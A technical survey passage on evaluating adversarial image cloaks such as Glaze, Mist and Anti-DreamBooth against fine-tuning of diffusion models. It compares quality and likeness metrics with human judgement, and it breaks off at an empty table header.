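# Evaluating image cloaks against the fine-tuning of generative models: metrics, baselines and adaptive attackers

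## How a cloak is meant to stop fine-tuning, and what a test must show

An image cloak is a small perturbation that an artist or a private person adds to a picture before publishing it, so that anyone who later trains an image generator on that picture gets a poor imitation of the style or the face. The first cloaking tools for text-to-image generators appeared in 2023, and Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, reported more than a million downloads. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) reported protection success above 92% under normal conditions for their tool of the same name, but Hönig and colleagues found that simple image processing defeats the protection of Glaze and two rival tools. The two groups used different methods to train the imitating model and prepare its images, and they asked the people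 who judged the results different questions.

### The generator and its fine-tuning

In nearly all of this research, the base model, the pretrained generator an imitator starts from, is a latent diffusion model. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to save computation. An autoencoder has an encoder $\mathcal{E}$, which compresses an image $x$ into a smaller array of numbers, the latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and a decoder, which turns a latent back into an image. A second network, the denoiser, works only on latents. A text encoder converts the prompt into a condition $c$, which steers the denoiser.

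Training the denoiser means taking the latent of a training image, mixing in random noise $\epsilon$ to a degree that depends on a step number $t$, and having the network predict the noise. The denoising loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$L(\theta; x, c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the denoiser's weights and $z_t$ for the noised latent. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, guided by the prompt, and decodes the result. The autoencoder needs training only once and normally stays fixed, so whatever the denoiser learns about a picture has passed through the same encoder. Most cloak studies use Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of models that follows this design.

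Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a few images of one style or person. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses three to five pictures of a subject. It captions each picture with a rare string of characters and a class word, such as "a [V] dog", and updates all layers of the model until prompts with that string produce that particular dog. Alone, this training weakens the model's ability to generate other dogs and narrows the range of poses it can draw. DreamBooth therefore adds a second denoising loss term, computed on pictures of ordinary dogs that the model generated before fine-tuning.

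A method that needs less computation comes from work on language models. *LoRA* (2021) describes how to freeze the original weights and train only small added matrices, which cut the number of trainable parameters for GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000. *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization* (Zheng, Liang and Wu, 2023) states that LoRA combined with DreamBooth accounts for more than 90% of open-source customization. Textual inversion, an older alternative, leaves the model unchanged and learns only a new word vector for the subject.

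Suppose a painter named Marta Oldfield shows 18 gouaches of harbours on her website. An attacker downloads them, captions each with her name and fine-tunes a base model on them. When prompted for a railway station "by Oldfield", the model now produces one in her colours and brushwork, even though she never painted a railway station.

### A problem with two levels

Oldfield, the defender, may change each painting $x_i$ by a perturbation $\delta_i$ whose largest change to any pixel value stays within a limit $\eta$, the strength of the cloak. She wants the attacker's finished model to imitate her badly. Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, wrote this down for photographs of people as an optimisation with another optimisation inside it:

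$$\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n} A(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\mathrm{DB}}(\theta;\, x_i + \delta_i), \qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \eta$$

In the inner problem, the attacker picks the weights $\theta^*$ that best fit the cloaked images under the DreamBooth loss $L_{\mathrm{DB}}$. The defender solves the outer problem, where $A$ measures how well the resulting model imitates. Unlike a perturbation that fools an image classifier with fixed weights, a cloak has to work on a model that the attacker will train on the cloaked images.

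No tool solves this problem directly. Testing each candidate perturbation would require a complete fine-tuning run, and the defender does not know which base model, captions or training method the attacker will choose. There is also no agreed formula for $A$. Van Le and colleagues counted a defence as successful if the generated pictures are badly degraded, show no recognisable person, or show the wrong person, and no single measure covers all three outcomes. Even with a formula for $A$, computing a gradient from the finished picture back to the perturbation would be impractical, because the generator works through a long series of random denoising steps.

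Tools therefore compute the cloak on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the attacker's, and replace $A$ with something easier to calculate, often the denoising loss. Van Le and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. The first fine-tunes the surrogate on clean photographs, freezes it, and searches for perturbations that raise its loss. The second alternates between updating the perturbations and training the surrogate on the perturbed photographs, which mimics the attacker's situation more closely. The alternating method did better on the VGGFace2 set of faces, where the share of generated pictures in which a detector found no face rose from 7% without a cloak to 56% with the frozen surrogate and 63% with the alternating one. It did slightly worse on CelebA-HQ, where the share rose from 10% to 34% with the frozen surrogate and 31% with the alternating one.

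Zheng and colleagues objected to the replacement of $A$. Raising the denoising loss makes a cloaked image improbable under the surrogate model, but the defender wants ugly or useless output, and an ugly picture need not be improbable. Their own cloak pulls the surrogate's predictions for every protected image towards one chaotic, high-contrast pattern, which the attacker's model then learns. Van Le and colleagues had also tried steering all images towards a common target, but on VGGFace2 their targeted versions left the rate of missing faces at 7%, the same as with no defence. Zheng and colleagues report that the choice of target has a large effect, which would explain at least part of the difference between the two results.

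### Where the cloaks aim

Some cloaks target the encoder. The best-known example is PhotoGuard, which Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) presented in two versions in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*. The encoder version perturbs the image so that its latent moves towards that of a blank picture. The other version runs the optimisation through the whole diffusion model, which takes a lot of computation, and *MIRAGE* (2026) gives this as the reason PhotoGuard and later tools turned to the encoder alone. PhotoGuard was designed to disrupt editing, in which someone gives a model a single image and asks for changes, without any fine-tuning. Shan and colleagues judged it unsuited to stopping imitation because it spreads its small perturbation across every feature of the picture, including the shape and position of objects.

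Other cloaks attack the denoiser. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdvDM, which repeatedly picks a random noise level and adjusts the pixels slightly to raise the denoising loss of an unchanged model. Anti-DreamBooth raises the same loss on a surrogate model that it also fine-tunes.

Liang and Wu (2023) combined the two approaches in *Mist*, and their tests on Van Gogh paintings show why the target matters. They measured precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of the originals, so a low value means the imitation failed.

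| Fine-tuning method | No cloak | Encoder cloak | Denoiser cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| DreamBooth | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Both cloaks almost entirely prevented imitation under textual inversion, which leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged. According to Liang and Wu, DreamBooth weakens a cloak aimed at the denoiser because it retrains those weights, but the encoder stays frozen and so remains a fixed target. This explanation fits the ordering in the table, but the evidence comes from a single painter whose work the base model had very probably already learned.

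Glaze targets an artwork's style. It uses a style-transfer model $\Omega$ to repaint the artwork $x$ in a different style $T$, such as that of a Van Gogh oil painting, while keeping the subject and layout. It then looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimises the distance between $\Phi(x+\delta)$ and $\Phi(\Omega(x,T))$, where $\Phi$ is the feature extractor of an image generator. Because the artwork and its repainted version share their content, the perturbation should mainly affect brushwork and colour. Glaze limits the perturbation by capping LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of the difference between two images that is designed to match what viewers notice, whereas the other tools cap the change to each pixel.

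Papers use these family names inconsistently. In Stable Diffusion the feature extractor is the encoder, so Hönig and colleagues group Glaze with Mist as encoder attacks. *DCT-Shield* (2025) describes AdvDM as a mixture of encoder and denoiser attack, although the objective Liang and colleagues published for AdvDM contains only the denoising loss.

Nightshade is often mentioned alongside these tools but has a different purpose. *Nightshade* (2023) presents prompt-specific poisoning attacks, in which altered images scraped into a training set corrupt what the model produces for a chosen concept. The aim is to pressure developers to license their data. Nightshade gives an artist no assurance that an imitator with 18 of her paintings will fail. Testing it requires training a model on a contaminated collection and examining the output for the poisoned prompt, so its results are weak evidence about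 cloaks, and vice versa.

### The parties and the steps of a test

Shan and colleagues assume that the artist has a laptop and a public feature extractor, and that the imitator has the weights of a good base model, the artworks, ample computing power and knowledge that the tool exists. Hönig and colleagues give the imitator full control over the downloaded images and the training, but assume in the artist's favour that every image online carries a cloak. In both accounts, the artist publishes first and cannot alter a file that someone has already saved.

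In every evaluation, the tester cloaks a set of images, may purify them (process them to weaken the cloak), fine-tunes a base model on them, generates new pictures from a list of prompts, and scores those pictures. Hönig and colleagues used 18 images from each of ten artists, generated pictures for ten prompts per artist, and had five people judge each comparison. Van Le and colleagues cloaked four photographs of each of 50 people per dataset and generated 30 pictures for every prompt.

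A choice at any step can decide the outcome. In Liang and Wu's DreamBooth test, the precision under the denoiser cloak was 0.38. When they cropped the cloaked paintings and enlarged them again before training, it rose to 0.96, higher than the 0.88 for uncloaked paintings treated in the same way. A weak fine-tuning set-up, by contrast, makes a cloak look effective because it imitates badly with or without one. Hönig and colleagues guarded against this by first checking that their training could imitate the artists from clean images, but they still found cases where it could not.

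Scoring also needs reference images. Van Le and colleagues compared generated faces with the person's clean photographs. Liang and colleagues' procedure for AdvDM compares the generated pictures with the cloaked ones, so a model that faithfully reproduced the cloak's texture might be scored as a good imitator.

### Five blanks in a claim of protection

The claim that a cloak works is incomplete without the images, the attacker, the model, the measure and the cloak's visibility, since each can change the result. A complete claim about Oldfield, with invented numbers, might read: "All 18 gouaches were cloaked at a strength of 8/255, with an average LPIPS of 0.10. An attacker then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA on the files as downloaded. Judges recognised her style in 20% of the generated pictures, compared with 90% when the attacker trained on the originals."

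A single artwork is enough for an imitation, as Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, and the same cloak at the same strength protects some artworks far better than others. Suppose an attacker trains on one gouache at a time, and protection is scored from 0, where the cloak changed nothing, to 1, where the imitation failed completely. If twelve gouaches score 0.8 and six score 0.2, the average is 0.6, but a third of Oldfield's work has little protection. Protection also depends on whether the attacker has older, uncloaked copies. When Van Le and colleagues cloaked all four photographs of a person, the similarity between generated and real faces was 0.33. With two of the four uncloaked, it was 0.53, not far below the 0.63 for no cloak. Shan and colleagues reported a more optimistic result for art, where 87.2% of the artists they surveyed rated Glaze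 successful when only a quarter of the online works were cloaked.

Oldfield's claim covers only an attacker who trains on the files as the website serves them. It does not cover one who purifies the files first, or who picks a method with Oldfield's particular tool in mind (an adaptive attack), however large the number in the claim.

If Oldfield computed the cloak on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the attacker uses the same model, the result describes how the cloak performs when the two models match. Shan and colleagues started from that assumption and relaxed it in later tests. Results also become dated as new base models come out. Kang and colleagues, writing in 2026, ran their main benchmark on Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022, with additional checks on version 1.5 and SDXL, but an imitator today can choose among much newer generators.

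Whether a cloak has failed depends on what the test measures. If 80 of 100 generated harbour pictures carry a coarse woven texture, yet judges still name Oldfield as the painter of 70, the cloak succeeds on a measure of image quality but fails on a measure of style. Which measure matters more to Oldfield depends on whether she fears losing sales or being embarrassed. Nobody will buy spoiled prints, but pictures that are recognisably hers can still embarrass her.

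Cloaking can visibly alter an image, and a cloak's strength setting is an unreliable guide to how visible the changes are. The standard settings of Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth are both 0.05, but Glaze's limits LPIPS, while Anti-DreamBooth's limits pixel changes and produced an average LPIPS of 0.21 on the VGGFace2 photographs. Van Le and colleagues also tested other limits. At a limit of 0.01, LPIPS was 0.01 and face similarity fell only from 0.63 to 0.58. At a limit of 0.15, similarity fell to 0.15 and LPIPS reached 0.50. To get that much protection, Oldfield would have to display visibly damaged harbour pictures in her shop window.

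## Automated scores for the output of the fine-tuned model

A cloak can spoil an imitation by lowering the quality of the pictures or by giving them somebody else's face or style. Papers on cloaks often report both effects as "protection", but one can occur without the other. Van Le and colleagues showed 40 participants pictures from models trained on photographs of 50 people, and asked them to count the good-quality pictures and the pictures of the correct person in each set. Cloaking cut the average number of good pictures from 4.72 to 0.42, but the number showing the correct person fell less, from 3.70 to 1.16. At least six in ten of the pictures that participants still recognised were therefore of poor quality. Poor quality does little to help a woman who fears fake pictures of herself in compromising scenes if people can still recognise her.

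Most evaluations produce too many pictures for people to judge, so testers rely on automated scores. Some measure a picture's quality, and others measure its likeness to a person or a style.

### Scores for picture quality

The Fréchet Inception distance, FID, compares two sets of pictures. The Inception image classifier turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, the tester fits a Gaussian distribution to each set, and FID is the distance between the two distributions:

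$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_g - \mu_r\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the generated set ($g$) and the reference set ($r$). A low FID means that the generated pictures resemble the references, so the defender wants it high. The meaning of a high value depends on the references. If they show the subject, FID can rise because the pictures are bad, the face is wrong, or the backgrounds differ. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) uses about 5,000 reference faces that exclude every test subject. With references like these, FID measures whether the output looks like a normal photograph of any face, not whether it looks like the subject.

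BRISQUE scores an image without comparing it to a reference. In an ordinary photograph, the brightness of each pixel relative to its neighbours follows a regular statistical pattern, which blur, noise and compression disturb. BRISQUE measures this disturbance and converts it into a score using a regression fitted to human ratings of damaged photographs. Lower scores are better, and they can be negative. The score ignores what the picture shows, so a sharp face with three eyes can score well. Paintings and textures invented by a generator also need not have the same statistics as the photographs used to fit the regression.

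CLIP-IQA builds on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The tester compares the picture with two opposite captions, such as "Good photo." and "Bad photo.", and computes

$$q = \frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+} + e^{s_-}}$$

where $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the scaled similarities to the good and the bad caption. The result lies between 0 and 1, and higher means better. CLIP has seen a vast range of images, so this score can register damage that BRISQUE misses, but it still contains no information about whom the picture should show.

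LIQE also uses CLIP. It compares the picture with captions for five quality grades, from bad to perfect, and averages the grades, weighted by how well each caption fits. Scores therefore run from 1 to 5, and higher is better. The appendix of *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (Ye, Chen and Wang, 2025) describes lower LIQE scores as better, but in its results table a low score correctly counts as a sign of damage. Under the strongest cloaks, the paper's LIQE values fall to 1.00, the bottom grade.

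### Eight cloaks, four verdicts

Ye and colleagues tested eight cloaks in a single set-up. They took 50 identities from the VGGFace2 face dataset and 50 artists from the WikiArt painting dataset, with eight images for each. For each identity or artist, they kept four images clean as references and cloaked the other four, at strengths of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. They then fine-tuned a model with DreamBooth on each cloaked group and generated pictures from the same prompts each time.

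The cloaks include AdvDM, Mist, PhotoGuard and the two versions of Anti-DreamBooth, one alternating (ASPL) and one with a frozen surrogate (FSGM, which other papers spell FSMG). MetaCloak optimises over several surrogates and random image transformations. SimAC chooses which denoising steps to attack and accounts for image frequencies. SDS replaces the usual gradient of the denoising loss with an approximation that takes less compute. The table gives the results on faces, averaged over the four strengths.

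| Cloak | BRISQUE (lower = better picture) | FID (lower = closer to references) | CLIP-IQA (higher = better picture) | LIQE (higher = better picture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.81 | 199.9 | 0.860 | 2.92 |
| FSGM | −3.20 | 328.9 | 0.635 | 1.03 |
| AdvDM | 3.22 | 344.2 | 0.623 | 1.04 |
| ASPL | 6.25 | 356.4 | 0.562 | 1.02 |
| MetaCloak | 10.46 | 381.3 | 0.597 | 1.19 |
| SimAC | 12.78 | 362.5 | 0.526 | 1.05 |
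| Mist | 16.90 | 379.1 | 0.762 | 1.76 |
| SDS | 17.97 | 374.7 | 0.784 | 1.81 |
| PhotoGuard | 19.86 | 362.6 | 0.767 | 1.99 |

Models trained on photographs cloaked with FSGM, AdvDM or ASPL get better BRISQUE scores than a model trained on the originals, even though all three cloaks do severe damage as measured by FID, CLIP-IQA and LIQE. This anomaly affects more cloaks on paintings, where five of the eight have a lower (better) BRISQUE than the undefended control's 19.99. FSGM is again lowest, at 6.61.

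Which cloak appears to do the most harm also depends on the score. Of the eight cloaks, PhotoGuard damages the output most by BRISQUE and least by LIQE. The rank correlation between the two scores' orderings of the cloaks by damage is −0.90, close to a complete reversal.

Ye and colleagues interpret the differences as two kinds of damage, with Mist, PhotoGuard and SDS causing low-level distortion and SimAC and MetaCloak disrupting the meaning of the picture. This may be right, but it does not explain how a cloak could score better than the control. The cause more likely lies in BRISQUE itself, because dense, sharp texture can give neighbouring pixels much the same statistics as in a crisp photograph, even if a viewer would call the picture ruined. The benchmark does not test this explanation, but Park and colleagues found the same reversal when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA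 on a different set of faces. They measured a BRISQUE of 14.4 without a cloak, 12.0 with MetaCloak and 10.0 with Anti-DreamBooth.

A further weakness of BRISQUE as a measure of cloaks is that the output's score varies with that of the training photographs. Ye and colleagues found a correlation of 0.615 between the two across the 50 uncloaked identities. Someone with grainy phone pictures will tend to get grainy imitations even without a cloak.

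The benchmark reports inconsistent scores for its control, the undefended output. On faces, the summary table gives an FID of 199.9 and a CLIP-IQA of 0.860, but the detailed table gives 283.1 and 0.725, and the paper does not explain the difference. At a strength of 4/255, the FID result depends on which control is used. Every cloak raises FID above 199.9, but five of the eight stay below 283.1, which would mean that they made the imitations slightly closer to the references. From 8/255 upwards, all eight exceed both control values. BRISQUE and CLIP-IQA disagree about FSGM with either control, since its average BRISQUE is well below the detailed table's control value of 8.84, which indicates better quality, while its CLIP-IQA is worse than 0.725.

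A more serious gap is that Ye and colleagues do not measure likeness to the person or the artist, although they present the study as a test of identity protection and of defence against style imitation. The closest measure in their detailed results is a column that appears to give LIQE's probability that a picture shows a person. At 16/255 it is 0.88 for FSGM, slightly above the 0.81 of the undefended control, and only 0.21 for Mist. If that reading is correct, the pictures generated under FSGM still show people, who may well resemble the person the cloak was meant to protect.

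### Why PSNR and small-sample FID say little

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares two images pixel by pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals $10\log_{10}(1/\mathrm{MSE})$ decibels, where MSE is the mean squared difference. It is suitable for comparing a cloaked photograph with its original because their pixels line up, but a fine-tuned model generates a new scene, whose pixels don't correspond to those in the reference photograph.

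In the benchmark, undefended imitations of faces reach a PSNR of 9.18 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 35% of the full brightness range at every pixel. That is only 1.4 decibels more than the roughly 7.8 that two images of independent random pixels would score. The eight cloaks fall in between, at 8.2 to 8.9. On paintings, Mist scores 10.01 and the control 10.02. *InstantBooth* (2023), an early personalization method, had already concluded that comparing full images did not evaluate identity accurately, and compared detected faces instead.

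FID is unreliable when computed from few pictures. The covariance $\Sigma$ describes how 2,048 features vary together, but a sample of $n$ pictures can capture variation along at most $n-1$ independent directions, so 16 pictures of one person cover at most 15 of 2,048. The estimate then depends heavily on which 16 pictures the model generated, and small samples inflate the distance even between two sets from the same source. Park and colleagues judged 16 pictures too few for this reason and pooled all 320 outputs for each cloak, which helps, though 320 is still far below 2,048. The benchmark by Ye and colleagues has four clean references per identity, which gives at most 200 even after pooling.

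FID values also cannot be compared directly between papers. In *Protecting your portraits*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2024) introduced RID, a network that produces a cloak in a single pass, and reported that FID rose from 139.7 to over 300 as the cloak's strength increased to 12/255. When Park and colleagues ran RID's released weights at 12/255, they measured an FID of 95.3, compared with 80.6 without a cloak. The two groups used different fine-tuning, numbers of photographs and references, so their results do not contradict each other.

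### Scores for likeness

For faces, the usual measure is the identity score matching score, ISM. A detector looks for a face in each generated picture, a recognition network such as ArcFace turns the face into a vector (an embedding), and the tester compares this vector with the average embedding of the person's clean photographs. The face detection failure rate, FDFR, is the share of pictures in which the detector finds no face. If $D$ is the set of pictures with a detected face, out of $m$ pictures in total, then

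$$\mathrm{FDFR} = 1 - \frac{|D|}{m}, \qquad \mathrm{ISM} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{g \in D} \cos\big(f(g), \bar f\,\big)$$

where $f(g)$ is the embedding of picture $g$ and $\bar f$ the average embedding of the clean photographs. The defender wants a high FDFR and a low ISM. Cosines run from −1 to 1, and unrelated faces score close to 0.

ISM depends only on the face, so it ignores a tattoo, a uniform or a recognisable living room, any of which could identify someone to her colleagues. Distortion affects the score only if it changes the face's embedding. FDFR ignores whose face was detected and counts a picture of the subject from behind as a failed imitation. *InstantBooth* reports an inspection of some pictures in which its detector found no face, and all of them showed extremely distorted faces. That inspection was in 2023 and without cloaks, so it is limited reassurance that detection failures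 today also reflect distorted faces. FDFR also depends on the detector's confidence threshold, which Park and colleagues set at 0.9.

Papers compute ISM differently under the same name. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) compares each output with each of four reference photographs and averages the four similarities, instead of comparing it with the average embedding. The two procedures give different numbers for identical pictures. For unit-length embeddings $f_1,\dots,f_4$ with mean $\bar f$,

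$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\cos\big(f(g), f_i\big) = \|\bar f\,\| \cdot \cos\big(f(g), \bar f\,\big)$$

and $\|\bar f\,\|$ is below 1 unless the four photographs have identical embeddings. Suppose that any two of the photographs have a similarity of 0.6. Then $\|\bar f\,\|$ is about 0.84, and a picture that scores 0.50 by one method scores 0.42 by the other.

Differences in training matter at least as much. Guo and colleagues regarded a fall in ISM from 0.59 to about 0.4 as a successful defence, but in the tests by Park and colleagues, imitations from uncloaked photographs already scored only 0.454. An ISM of 0.4 is therefore meaningful only alongside the undefended value from the same experiment.

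For art, recent papers use CSD and ArtSim. CSD is a CLIP image encoder trained further on style-tagged pictures so that pictures in the same style have similar features. ArtSim uses features from a network trained to identify the artist and period of about 250,000 artworks. Kang and colleagues define both scores as the average cosine similarity between each generated picture and the original artwork. A higher score means a closer imitation, so the defender wants a low one.

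If Marta Oldfield's harbour gouaches resemble many others that the base model has seen, the model may have a fairly high CSD before any fine-tuning, which leaves little increase for a cloak to prevent. Kang and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the base model's result and the result of training on the original images. Even after rescaling, a low CSD can mean either that the model produced a competent harbour in someone else's style or that it produced coloured static. ArtSim has a further weakness because it was trained on labelled artists and periods, and a little-known living painter may fit none of them well.

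Some papers also report general CLIP similarity, which measures subject and style together. On WikiArt, Park and colleagues found that AdvDM lowered CSD from 0.379 to 0.359, which suggests slight protection, but raised CLIP similarity from 0.774 to 0.781, which suggests none. Differences this small may be noise. Genre shift is a coarser test that uses CLIP only to check whether the output still belongs to the artist's genre.

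### A sharp picture of the wrong person

*Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025) presents a cloak designed to produce this case. It steers fine-tuning on the protected photographs towards the weights that photographs of another chosen person would have produced. When Stable Diffusion 1.4 was fine-tuned on about 12 photographs per person, cloaked at a strength of 0.05, the ISM between the output and the protected person fell from 0.536 to 0.202, and the ISM with the chosen target rose from 0.042 to 0.393.

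Quality scores barely reflect the new cloak's protection. The detector found a face in every picture, with and without the cloak. SER-FIQ estimates how usable a face picture is from how stable its embedding remains when parts of the recognition network are dropped at random. It was 0.80 with the cloak and 0.78 without. BRISQUE worsened from 1.40 to 11.51, but this was much less than under the rival cloaks, for which Lee and colleagues measured 23.69 to 32.74. A tester who looked only at quality would rank the new cloak last, although the pictures generated under it resemble the protected person least.

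ISM gets this case right but doesn't show why the score dropped. In the same experiment, the targeted version of Anti-DreamBooth reached a similar ISM of 0.226 by damaging the faces so badly that their SER-FIQ was 0.48 and the detector failed on 13% of the pictures. Only the similarity to the target shows that the first cloak substituted another person (0.393), while Anti-DreamBooth mostly caused damage (0.147). The substituted face still partly resembles the original person. Its score of 0.202 is well above the 0.042 for two unrelated people, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the identities sometimes blend.

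### A noisy picture of the right person

SDS(−), the variant of SDS that lowers the denoising loss instead of raising it, shows the opposite failure. In the face tests by Park and colleagues, it raised BRISQUE from 14.4 to 22.8, which would count as protection if BRISQUE were the only metric. But ISM also rose, from 0.454 to 0.502, and the share of pictures without a detected face fell from 2.5% to 0.6%. The increase in ISM is not evidence of protection, though it may be chance, since the test covered 20 people and the paper gives no margin of error.

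Lee and colleagues found a milder example in ACE, Zheng and colleagues' chaotic-pattern cloak, though they used only its targeted part. Of all the cloaks they compared, it had the worst BRISQUE (32.74) but also the highest remaining likeness (an ISM of 0.405). Park and colleagues describe the same pattern in their sample pictures, where most older cloaks cover the output with noise and texture but usually leave the subject recognisable.

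For Oldfield, the equivalent would be a picture of a railway station in her colours and brushwork, with a coarse weave over it. The weave would affect the CLIP-IQA score. CSD might fall too, depending on whether the network encodes the weave as part of the style, so someone would have to look at the pictures to interpret a low CSD.

### A set with few faces

ISM averages only over pictures in which the detector found a face, and these are likely to be the least damaged ones. A strong cloak can therefore leave a handful of good likenesses and a high ISM. Suppose a tester generates 16 pictures from each of three models:

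| Training photographs | Faces found | FDFR | ISM | ISM × detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cloak | 16 of 16 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cloak A | 4 of 16 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Cloak B | 16 of 16 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Cloak A appears to do almost nothing when judged by ISM alone, even though 12 of its 16 pictures contain no detectable face. Multiplying ISM by the detection rate corrects this, giving 0.48 × 4/16 = 0.12. Park and colleagues call this product, (1 − FDFR) × ISM, FSS.

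The product is also flawed, because it rates cloaks A and B as equally good. An attacker who trains on photographs with cloak A can throw away 12 failures and keep four convincing fakes. With cloak B he gets 16 clear faces, none of which resembles the victim. If a single fake is enough to do harm, cloak B is a much better defence. This difference is visible only when an evaluation reports FDFR and ISM side by side or, better still, the best match in the set.

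The order of multiplying and averaging also affects the score. Park and colleagues multiply the detection rate by the ISM for each person and then average over people. Suppose one person has a detection rate of 1 and an ISM of 0.4, and another has a rate of 0.25 and an ISM of 0.1. Multiplying first gives an average of 0.21, whereas multiplying the two averages gives 0.16. The difference is small for their own cloak. They report 0.061, and their average FDFR of 0.394 and average ISM of 0.106 would give 0.064.

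Some papers make the correction without renaming the score. *Privacy Protection Against Personalized Text-to-Image Synthesis via Cross-image Consistency Constraints* (2025) sets the ISM to zero for every picture without a detected face. The average over all $m$ pictures then equals the mean ISM of the detected faces times the detection rate, which is the adjusted ISM. Comparing this score with another paper's plain ISM overrates the cloak, and treating it and FDFR as independent evidence counts the missing faces twice. All these versions also assume that a picture without a detected face has no likeness, which is false whenever hair, build or clothing makes the person recognizable.

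### How closely the scores follow human judgement

The most direct comparison of automated scores with human judgement comes from a related problem and predates most current cloaks. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (Sun, Gazagnadou et al., 2023) studied attacks that reconstruct training pictures from the gradients of an image classifier. For each reconstruction, five annotators judged whether they could recognise what it showed. The study then ranked 14 classifiers by how much their reconstructions revealed, once according to the annotators and once according to each automated score. Kendall's rank correlation with the annotators' ranking, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.29 for SSIM (a measure of structural similarity), 0.40 for LPIPS and 0.56 for FID. This means that FID put roughly 78% of the pairs of classifiers in the same order as the annotators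 did.

Sun and colleagues also scored each set of reconstructions by how many a classifier recognised. The correlation with human judgement was 0.70 for a classifier with 82% accuracy on ordinary test pictures and 0.50 for one with 65%. By analogy, a good recognition network such as ArcFace should follow human judgement of likeness better than a pixel or quality score does, and a weak one might not. However, blurred reconstructions differ a great deal from the output of a model trained on cloaked photographs, so the same correlation values can't be assumed for that output.

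In Guo and colleagues' tests, RID scored slightly worse than two slower cloaks, but they argued from visual inspection of examples that its protection was comparable. They may have been right, but readers then have to trust the choice of examples instead of the scores.

Kang and colleagues used human raters to interpret the scores. They sorted pictures into 20 ranges by protection score, from 0 to 1, and drew 30 random cases from each range. Raters saw the artwork, an imitation from the original and an imitation from the cloaked copy, without knowing the cloak or its strength. They then chose the range in which about half of the cloaked imitations had lost the style or become too distorted to use. Five raters placed this point between 0.35 and 0.60 for CSD and between 0.45 and 0.60 for ArtSim, and four raters placed it between 0.10 and 0.30 for CLIP-IQA. The medians were 0.40, 0.50 and 0.20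 respectively, so the same value can indicate quite different levels of protection on different scores.

This exercise sets a threshold but does not measure how often a score and a viewer agree about a single picture. The instruction also combines lost style with distortion, so a rater could pass a badly distorted picture that was still clearly in the artist's style. None of these cloak studies reports a correlation between ISM or CSD and human judgement of fine-tuned output. A large gap, such as the fall in FSS from 0.443 to 0.061 that Park and colleagues report for their own cloak, is probably visible to anyone. Their figures for AdvDM and RID, 0.345 and 0.362, are too close to be a good reason for preferring one over the other.

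## Human judgement of imitation

Automated scores can change for reasons unrelated to likeness, so the two studies that disagree most about Glaze both relied on human judges. Shan and colleagues showed artists a set of imitations and asked how well the protection had worked. Hönig and colleagues showed paid online workers two imitations, one from a model trained on cloaked art and one from a model trained on the originals, and asked which was better. Both studies report percentages, but the percentages cannot be compared without a conversion.

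### Ratings by artists

Each participant in the Glaze study saw four imitations of an artist next to four genuine works by that artist, then rated the protection's success on a five-point scale from "not successful at all" to "very successful". Shan and colleagues define the artist-rated protection success rate as the share of participants who chose one of the top two grades. The sets covered 13 victims, four working artists and nine historical painters, and at least ten participants rated each set. The main survey had 1,156 artists, and 151 of them volunteered for a longer follow-up.

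As a control, participants also rated imitations from models trained on uncloaked art. For Stable Diffusion imitations of the working artists, they judged the protection successful in 4.6% of ratings without a cloak and 94.3% with one. Raters could also tell a weak cloak from a strong one. Fawkes, a cloak designed against face recognition, had a success rate of 41.0% when Shan and colleagues adapted it to artworks.

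The result depends on how the tester counts the middle grade. Suppose 100 artists rate a cloak on Marta Oldfield's gouaches. Sixty choose one of the top two grades, 30 choose the middle one and ten go lower. The protection success rate is 60%, but a tester who counted the middle grade as a success would report 90%. The same ambiguity arose when Shan and colleagues asked artists directly how well a model had imitated 23 artists from uncloaked work. Of the participants, 77% called the imitation successful or very successful, 19% called it somewhat successful, and fewer than 5% called it unsuccessful. The failure rate for undefended imitation is therefore 23% if "somewhat successful" counts as a failure and under 5% if it doesn't.

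### Genre shift beside the ratings

Ratings are slow to collect, so Shan and colleagues added an automated measure, CLIP-based genre shift. CLIP compares each generated picture with 40 genre labels, 27 from the history of painting and 13 from digital art. The genre shift rate is the share of pictures for which the victim's genre is not among the three best-fitting labels. A high rate is supposed to mean good protection.

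The table sets the two measures side by side. DALL-E-mega is an open-source generator that produces worse pictures than Stable Diffusion.

| Base model | Victims | Artists' rating, no cloak | Artists' rating, Glaze | Genre shift, no cloak | Genre shift, Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
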